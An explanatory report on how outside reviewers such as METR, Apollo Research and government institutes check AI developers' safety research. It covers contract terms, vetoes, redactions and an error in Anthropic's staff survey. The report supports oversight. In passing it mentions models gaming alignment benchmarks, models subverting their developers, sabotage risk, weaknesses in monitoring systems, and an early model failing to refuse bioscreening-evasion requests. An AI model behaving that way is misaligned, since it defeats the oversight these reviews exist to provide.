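# What outside reviewers may say about flaws in AI developers' safety research

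## Who reviews developers' safety research, and what they can find wrong

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, publish research on how dangerous those models are and how well their safeguards work. They also let some outside reviewers (people or organisations not on the developer's staff) check it. Much of the evidence is confidential, so most reviewers see it only after they sign a contract that sets what they may say about a mistake and to whom. A few statutes let reviewers say more or protect those who report a danger to the authorities.

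### What developers publish, and why outsiders check it

Most published safety claims appear in system cards, risk reports or alignment papers. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, the model's ability to improve AI, the safeguards, and OpenAI's internal use of the model. In a risk report, the developer says how dangerous it thinks its models are and gives its evidence. Anthropic argued in a pilot report of summer 2025 that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control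 of their AI agents.) Alignment papers are research papers on how to make models behave as their makers intend.

A developer that finds its own model too dangerous has to delay or restrict a product, which is reason enough to want a second opinion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says one purpose of outside assessment is to protect against "self-confirmation". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) focuses more on secrecy, explaining that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

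AI agents now do some safety research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after a first trial. Models are less reliable at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that the best model matched experts' preferences between pairs of safety proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. In *TasteVal*, however, Sherburn (2026) found that the best model outperformed human experts at designing experiments on a fixed problem. Outside checking becomes more important when models can do research but judge proposals less reliably than people do.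 *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could produce badly misleading safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

### Four kinds of reviewer

Some reviewers have signed no agreement with the developer. One is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) went through OpenAI's system card topic by topic four days after it came out. These reviewers work only from public material, so they can spot a weak inference or two passages that contradict each other, but they cannot compare a published number with the log it came from.

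A commissioned reviewer sees unpublished material after signing a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids revealing information received in confidence. Some of OpenAI's assessors run their own tests on a model before release, and some are subject experts who try it on tasks from their field. Others review methods. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to criticise its experiments on worst-case misuse, because few organisations could have rerun them. Some commissioned reviewers are unpaid. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, which some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

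Nondisclosure agreements are usually secret themselves, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its own. They define confidential information very broadly. It covers anything about the company's business, technology or research that the assessor gains access to through the work, the terms of the agreement, and also the assessor's own "work product". A reviewer who discovers a flaw under such a contract has therefore produced a piece of confidential information. The definition leaves out three things:

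- information that is public through no fault of the reviewer
- information the reviewer can show they already rightfully had
- information that came from a third party who was free to share it

Under another excerpt, the duty of confidence ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The reviewer may also make disclosures that a law or court order requires, if the reviewer tries to limit them and lets the other side take part in the proceeding. That exception probably would not cover a letter that a worried reviewer sends to a regulator unasked, because no law required it. None of the excerpts makes an exception for errors or overstated claims.

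Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. One argument for them is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

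OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The word "embedded" covers quite different arrangements. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff can read the raw reasoning text of a handful of models and study some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment tests, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to "employee-level" access, the phrase OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used when he promised the programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the promise.

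Government institutes are the fourth kind of reviewer. OpenAI works with two of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Their staff are public servants, so the law on official information binds them in addition to any agreement between the institute and a developer. The institutes also do open research. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, available on the UK institute's site, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models. A developer that cites good scores on several such benchmarks may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems to.

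One organisation can belong to several of these groups. METR has been a commissioned reviewer and an embedded evaluator, and it is a partner of the UK institute. It also has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. What METR's staff may say about a finding depends on which piece of work it came from.

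### Five kinds of flaw

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report about a filter meant to block requests for help with weapons. An outside reviewer could find five things wrong with the report.

| Kind of flaw | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A factual error | The developer reports 5,000 test requests; its logs show 500. |
| A conclusion the evidence does not support | The developer tested the filter only in English and concludes that it works in every language. |
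| An overstated claim | The filter stopped 94 attacks out of 100, and the developer calls it "impossible to bypass". |
| An omission | Testers found one phrasing that got through every time, and the developer leaves it out. |
| A public version that differs from the private one | Privately the developer writes that an expert could probably get past the filter; publicly, that this is unlikely. |

METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, which is a factual error. METR's larger objection was that the survey could not support the conclusion even without that error, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research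 had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report of such automation supported it. An unsupported conclusion can still be true, so a reviewer who finds that the evidence is insufficient has to take care not to imply that the conclusion is false.

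Overstatement often comes from a single word. Chen and colleagues later retitled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "Reliably" and narrowing the kind of failure.

Differences between the public and private versions of a report can be just as slight. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public sentence may well be accurate, but it is more confident than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have known that.

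A critic with no special access can find unsupported conclusions and many overstatements. Omissions and differences between two versions can mostly be found only by people who have seen the private material, and those people have nearly always signed an agreement limiting what they can say.

### Scientific disagreement and breaches of law

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is normal in AI safety research for two competent people to read the same evidence about a model and reach different conclusions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game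 them. In Cotra's view, companies rarely make claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

Reviewers and developers can disagree without anyone having lied or broken a rule. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR added that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

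The law mostly concerns whether a developer made a false statement without a reasonable basis or withheld something that a statute required it to disclose. California's SB 53, for instance, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Whistleblower laws generally cover reports of legal breaches, and some also cover reports of serious danger. They will seldom protect a reviewer who breaks a contract to publish a scientific criticism, such as that a survey was badly designed.

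A flaw can move from one category to the other. A miscounted answer is a slip when the developer first publishes it. It starts to look like a breach if a reviewer points it out, the developer knowingly repeats it in a document that the law requires to be accurate, and the number is important enough to mislead.

### Who may hear about a flaw

A reviewer who has found something wrong can take it to four audiences: the developer, a regulator, a legislature or the public.

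Every kind of reviewer may tell the developer anything. When SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with some outer safeguards switched off, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Reviewers can also report to a developer's board. Transluce, for example, will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

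A regulator, such as the AI Office, can demand changes or impose fines. Legislatures can hold hearings and ask for documents, though a company may decline to hand them over voluntarily. In December 2026, Liam Byrne asked Anthropic to give the House of Commons committee he chairs an unredacted METR report in confidence, in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Anthropic had already turned down his first request, citing commercially sensitive material. The public is the widest audience, and developers' contracts restrict disclosure to it most carefully.

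By default, a critic who signed nothing may report a flaw to any of the four, subject to defamation law, which makes people liable for false statements of fact that damage a reputation. If he also tested the developer's product, he accepted its terms of service, which may limit how he can probe the model.

A commissioned reviewer may tell people outside the developer only what her contract or a statute allows. Embedded evaluators are under the same rule and have seen far more confidential material, but some have negotiated better terms. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to make redactions but cannot veto its conclusions. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Staff of a government institute may say what the institute's agreements and public law permit, and the institute,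 not the individual researcher, normally decides what to publish.

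## Contract terms that control what a reviewer may publish

In most commissioned reviews of a developer's safety research, the developer hands over confidential material, the reviewer writes a draft, the developer reads it, and then some version of the draft may or may not be published. The contract can give the developer a say at every step. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the terms became much more favourable to reviewers, at least for a few well-known organisations. Because old and new terms overlapped, two reviews of the same developer published weeks apart could be subject to quite different rules.

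### What the reviewer receives

For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR says it received the unredacted report, an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also interviewed employees and sent follow-up questions, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR did all of this under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, with an informal understanding about the agreement's limits.

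Early in the process, METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to ask the company to confirm assumptions that METR expected its conclusions to depend on. METR published the checklist but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers, so readers have to trust METR that the answers were good enough.

By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to models it intends to release. It says it gives more access when a test requires it. Before the GPT-5 release, for example, cybersecurity and biosafety testers tried models with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

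Deeper access means that more of what the reviewer learns is confidential. One of OpenAI's published contract clauses treats everything an assessor discovers through a "Non-Public Model" as OpenAI's confidential information, and it counts every version and snapshot separately. Suppose an assessor tests an early snapshot in May, OpenAI releases a retrained version in June, and the assessor wants to publish in July. The tested snapshot is still unreleased, so the results stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees in writing. OpenAI is evidently willing to agree in some cases, since SecureBio published its finding that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused certain requests.

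Another clause, apparently from a different agreement, lifts the duty of confidence from non-commercial research on model versions that OpenAI has released to the public. A reviewer under that clause who finds a problem in an unreleased model could wait for the release and repeat the test on the public version. But the problem may not appear there, for example if the final version has extra safeguards, and the original finding, though correct, would then stay confidential.

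Contracts can also limit how a reviewer uses information from earlier work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, used some non-public information that Anthropic had given METR for an earlier review. OpenAI's published clause gives an assessor less freedom, allowing it to use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. If a log from last year's job contradicted a claim in this year's system card, the assessor could not use the log in an independent critique, even without quoting it.

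### Who reads the draft

Publication review is the developer's right to read a text before it appears. The mildest form gives the developer little more than advance notice. In May 2026 METR published a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, but METR was not asking for their approval. METR still made small edits for accuracy and added some information after reading their comments.

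OpenAI's contract clause is much stricter. An assessor may use its own work for research, academic publication or teaching only if the use is non-commercial, the assessor does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI gives the text "approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. The clause also sets no deadline for a reply and names nobody who could settle a dispute, so OpenAI could in principle block a text by never replying.

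OpenAI does approve publications. It cites as examples METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on o1, and an assessment of GPT-5 by the security company Irregular.

It makes sense to let a developer check a review's facts, because reviewers misread logs and the people who wrote the code can often spot the mistake in a minute. But the review may be about the developer's own accuracy. Suppose a reviewer writes that a filter's 94% success rate is misleading because the test set was too easy. The developer replies that 94% is the correct figure, so "misleading" is inaccurate. The reviewer can keep the sentence and note the disagreement if the contract only requires her to listen, but if it requires written approval, she can keep the sentence only if the developer agrees.

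### Whether the developer can stop publication

A requirement for written approval is a veto in practice, and some agreements have used that word. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's May 2026 review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, although METR kept the right to say whether anything had been redacted. METR still published its judgement that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised a staff survey in which Anthropic had miscounted an answer.

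In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic still had the power to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after feedback but kept all its conclusions. The review came out on 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced better terms for METR, but the reviewers had started under the old terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, without the wider access in the announcement, and expected different terms in future.

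These two cases do not show that a veto is harmless, because every published review is one that the developer let through, and a review that a developer stopped would probably leave no public trace. Under OpenAI's broad definition of confidential information, for instance, an assessor whose paper OpenAI rejected could not easily say so. A veto can also affect a published review, because its authors know about the veto while they write. Nobody outside can measure how often either happens.

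On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR's embedded team may publish and kept only a right to require narrow redactions, Boero reported. The other organisations that evaluate Anthropic get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic named two of them, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Readers of a future report by one of these organisations should therefore check that organisation's own terms.

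OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded evaluators on 16 November 2026. All four can publish independently. OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Compared with the written approval in its 2025 clauses this is a large concession, but how much it helps the public depends on what each organisation is there to do:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results). According to the OpenAI text that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, METR will set its own priorities within that run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.
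- Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer, and one on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Each is to include the questions that Apollo could not assess.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers and will publish lessons along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

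A reviewer's right to set priorities matters almost as much as the right to publish. A developer that chooses every question can let the reviewer publish all the answers at little risk, because it can avoid questions likely to expose flaws.

### What the developer may cut

The agreements differ greatly in how much a developer may remove. Under the terms that Jurkovic and colleagues worked with, Anthropic could redact any part of the review, including the conclusion, so the redaction right was nearly as strong as the veto in the same terms. METR says that in its review of 5 November 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

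A right to redact any part of a review gives a developer more control than a right to redact only non-public information. Suppose a reviewer writes, "Only 12 of 40 engineers answered the survey, so it cannot support the claim." A developer with the first right can delete the whole sentence. A developer with the second can remove the 12 and the 40, which leaves the reader knowing that the survey cannot support the claim, but not why. Anthropic's redactions may be narrow in practice, but "any non-public information" is a wide category, because a reviewer with nearly an employee's access relies on such information almost everywhere.

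In that review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. METR bases both protections on "Our approach to working with AI companies", the principles it published on 14 October 2026, the day before Anthropic's announcement. METR presents them on its website as its current rules for such engagements. Under the older arrangement, a developer could veto a review outright, which left METR much more dependent on the developer's goodwill.

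Mowshowitz reports that under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but would be hard to enforce. Most unfavourable findings in an embedded assessment will rest on confidential evidence, so a company that dislikes a finding will usually have a legitimate reason to cut something. Apollo can respond by publicly explaining how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

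Apollo may publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in logs it has access to, it can publish this. If Apollo can't access the logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

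The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and half-remembered remarks, and it probably makes employees more willing to talk. It also makes the frankest evidence the hardest to publish. Readers learn something about a refusal if Apollo can write "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement about monitoring", but almost nothing if it can write only "some information was unavailable".

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public Frontier Risk Report. Companies could redact information or have it anonymised, but they did not approve the text. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective call. The public report therefore omits, without any note, some interesting details that supported its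 main claims. METR thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

All these terms make it easier for a reviewer to publish conclusions than evidence. Cotra argues that safety standards in a young science cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If the contract allows a reviewer to publish only the conclusion, nobody can find out whether another researcher would have interpreted the evidence differently.

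### Whether the reviewer may reveal that a review is taking place

OpenAI's definition of confidential information is arguably wide enough to include the fact that a review is under way. OpenAI has an ordinary commercial reason to keep that secret, because news that an outside organisation is testing an unreleased model would reveal that the model exists and help people guess when it will be released.

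METR also has its own rules for keeping secret which developer's unreleased model it is testing. In February 2026, it described six levels of confidentiality, with the developer's identity at the most restricted end. Only the researchers directly involved know the identity. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

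The policy covers less obvious leaks. A calendar entry can show up on the screen outside a meeting room. A bet on a public prediction market can give away inside knowledge. Staff should not even confirm that METR has no access to a model, because enough denials would reveal which model it can access. New employees practise handling these risks through mock questioning.

METR also restricts what its staff say about developers in general. Staff must base their comments only on public information, and they should say that they are doing so. An employee may say that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but should not say that no company has anything close to a certain capability, except in an official METR communication. Because METR staff test unreleased models, listeners would learn something about those models from such a remark. A METR researcher who has noticed a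 flaw in confidential material therefore cannot hint at it at a conference or on social media. The finding has to appear in METR's formal report, subject to whatever terms govern that report.

The embedded programmes of autumn 2026 are more open in this respect. Anthropic and OpenAI named the organisations when announcing the programmes, and Apollo and Transluce have said how long their stays are. Outsiders at least know to ask for a report if none appears.

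### If one side withdraws

The pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report had an unusual exit clause. METR let each company leave silently, for any reason, until the company had approved some of its non-public information for the public report. METR lists this option among the reasons the pilot could not provide robust accountability.

METR wrote the private reports before the companies approved any evidence, so a company could read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay. That timing makes the option to leave more valuable, and the company with the worst report would have the strongest reason to use it. If five companies joined such an exercise and the one with the weakest safeguards dropped out, the published report would cover only the other four. It would make the industry's safeguards look stronger than they are, and readers would not know that a fifth company had taken part. Nothing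 suggests that this happened in the pilot, but under the clause readers would not have been told if it had.

A fixed timetable for reports would make it harder to drop an assessment unnoticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate a problem. If evaluators publish every three months, people will notice when a report is missing.

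An organisation that quits because a developer has broken a promise about access still owes the developer confidentiality for what it saw. Even where OpenAI's two-year limit applies, the model will usually be obsolete by the time the duty ends. Apollo's right to publish the questions it could not assess lets it tell readers about narrowed access without revealing anything confidential. EconoTimes reported that METR's evaluators embedded at Anthropic use the company's equipment and workspace. If that arrangement ended suddenly, they would probably lose their working notes.

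### The terms side by side

| Date | Review or agreement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Depends on an informal understanding about the limits of a mutual nondisclosure agreement | Confidential information | METR could publish its checklist but not Anthropic's answers |
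| November 2025 | OpenAI's published contract clauses | Yes, by withholding written approval | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | The terms are themselves confidential |
| 8 May 2026 | METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report | Yes, general veto | Any part, since it could veto the whole | METR could say whether there were redactions |
| May 2026 | METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers | No | Its own non-public information | Companies could leave silently; one week's notice of the draft |
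| 15 October 2026 | Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team | No | Narrow redactions | Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights |
| 20 October 2026 | METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Yes, under older terms | Any part | Anthropic removed nothing |
| 5 November 2026 | METR's review of the automated R&D section of the same report | METR mentions no veto | Any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic made cuts and whether findings depended on them |
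| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | No | Confidential information | OpenAI may ask for a delay; Apollo needs attestation or independent proof for what employees tell it |

### What contracts leave untouched

Even the best of these agreements covers only the current review. None of the published terms obliges a developer to invite the same organisation back, and a developer may choose someone else to review its next model if a reviewer publishes unwelcome findings. OpenAI promises that payment does not depend on results, but this promise does not extend to further work.

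A reviewer can lose access, money and goodwill in this way. Access is the most important, because an organisation that specialises in unreleased models cannot do its job without them. The reviewer may also lose money, either from the developer, if it pays for reviews, or from donors who prefer to support evaluators with access. Goodwill is harder to define, but it determines whether an engineer answers a follow-up question in an hour or in three weeks.

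In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. METR was relatively selective about which redactions it would resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

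Part of this is ordinary editing, since any careful author drops a claim that is both shaky and beside the point. But the admission is important because METR says the relationship influenced these choices, even though no contract required any of them. Someone who read only the agreements would have concluded that the four companies had no control over METR's text. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

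The blogger SE Gyges (2026) makes the harshest version of this criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answers the title's question with "No". The post appeared on 16 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators and compared them to bank supervisors, but before Anthropic announced its terms. Gyges makes four main objections.

Gyges considers METR's social conflicts of interest the most serious. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit, since the profession would generally see a conflict if an auditor had lived with or dated the people under audit. The same would apply to the auditor's managers.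 Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. The tokens are worth a great deal, though Gyges does not suggest that METR would resell them. METR also has indirect links to investors in Anthropic who are the main backers of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR grew out of. More recently, METR received ten million dollars from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

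Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR's staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they do not "play nice", whereas a company cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires. Gyges ranks this objection last in importance, but it may well be the most important of the four for what a reviewer dares to publish, because it would apply equally to a well-funded evaluator with no friends at Anthropic.

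METR has a written policy on conflicts of interest. METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. The policy handles conflicts from direct payment better than conflicts from friendship, which donation rules cannot address, and disclosure tells readers about a conflict without removing it.

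METR is better placed on size and funding. Its website names at least 25 technical staff, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much money from donors, it can survive losing one developer's goodwill. METR is still tiny next to Anthropic, but its embedded team has a narrower job than checking the whole company.

In its announcement, Anthropic says it wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models and to be independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the equity requirement, but its operational independence is less clear because its team works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, with Anthropic's tokens. Anthropic can say it has less freedom to send evaluators away than Gyges supposed, since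 it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But the pledge is voluntary, and Anthropic could keep it by replacing METR with an organisation it found easier to deal with.

Anthropic concedes part of the criticism of its redactions. In its reply of 4 December 2026 to Byrne's House of Commons committee, the company accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. It called this a trade-off that it continues to assess.

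METR's record is perhaps the best evidence that a reviewer can criticise a developer harshly and still be invited back. In March 2026 a METR employee published several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in May METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In October Anthropic gave METR more access than before and gave up its veto. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than a month after METR had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. But both companies were under heavy public pressure to accept outside scrutiny that autumn, and dropping METR would have looked bad because it is the best-known organisation in the field. A small nonprofit on its first contract could not count on the same treatment. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims, so its record shows only how the companies reacted to the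 criticism it chose to publish.

Access also matters less if nobody acts on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A developer could keep an evaluator for years, approve every report and change nothing in response, without breaking any of the terms in the table.

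The law gives a reviewing organisation limited protection from retaliation. Most retaliation laws protect individuals from dismissal or demotion. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors, suppliers and organisations connected with the person who made a report, and it forbids blacklisting and cancelling contracts as retaliation. But it protects only reports of legal breaches, and reviewers who criticise weak evidence usually don't allege one. After such a review, a developer that does not want the organisation back can let the agreement expire, or decline another review by citing a tight schedule for the next model.

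## How an error is raised with the developer and corrected

Reviewers take most findings to the developer first, because the developer usually has the logs needed to settle who is right and only the developer can change its own text. Two of METR's reviews of Anthropic show this process. In May 2026, METR reported a mistake in a risk report that Anthropic had already published. In the 2025 pilot, METR commented on a draft, so Anthropic could fix problems before publication.

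### How METR grades an issue

METR sorts its disagreements with a developer under two headings. "Adequacy of information" covers evidence that the developer presents unclearly, or leaves out when it could easily supply it. "Analytical rigor" covers reasoning that doesn't support the claim. METR then gives each issue one of three grades:

- **Minor:** the issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
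- **Significant:** the issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the key conclusion.
- **Critical:** the issue is likely to affect the key conclusion.

METR records separately whether it agrees with each claim, so it can call the reasoning flawed and still agree.

METR grades an issue by how much it matters to the key conclusion, not by how bad the mistake is. If METR has its own reasons to believe the conclusion, it grades even a large gap in the developer's evidence as only significant. METR found no critical issues in the 2025 pilot or the May 2026 review. But in May it added that, without evidence from elsewhere, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers had fallen short. Readers can therefore infer little about the quality of the developer's argument from a finding of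 no critical issues.

### The survey of 16 employees

In its *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, Anthropic called the risk from automated research very low, mainly because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, let alone automate its AI research as a whole.

Anthropic's tests were no longer much help in showing this. The model had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided it could rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher only below 0.6. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). Anthropic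 summarised the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

Five of the 16 had first answered differently. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different Anthropic report that used the same survey, three had called it likely and two had thought it was already possible. Anthropic disclosed these first answers in the model's system card. It had followed up with the five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic on reflection.

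In that March review, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after the follow-up, and it treated Anthropic's "0 of 16" as a minor overstatement. During the next review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but someone who answered a different question has not answered this one. METR graded the sentence a significant issue and suggested an accurate version: one participant did not directly answer, and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. (Whether anyone could have reported the sentence under California's SB 53 is a separate question.)

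No outsider could have found this mistake in the public documents. METR itself had repeated the wrong count in March.

The missing answer probably matters less than how Anthropic followed up. It went back only to employees whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. If someone had misread the question and ticked "unlikely", nobody would have noticed. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

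The form's wording may have influenced employees' answers too. Its introduction stated that Anthropic would use the survey as a main input in deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next level in the company's safety policy. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR graded both the follow-up and the framing as minor.

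### Why "under 50%" cannot show a very low risk

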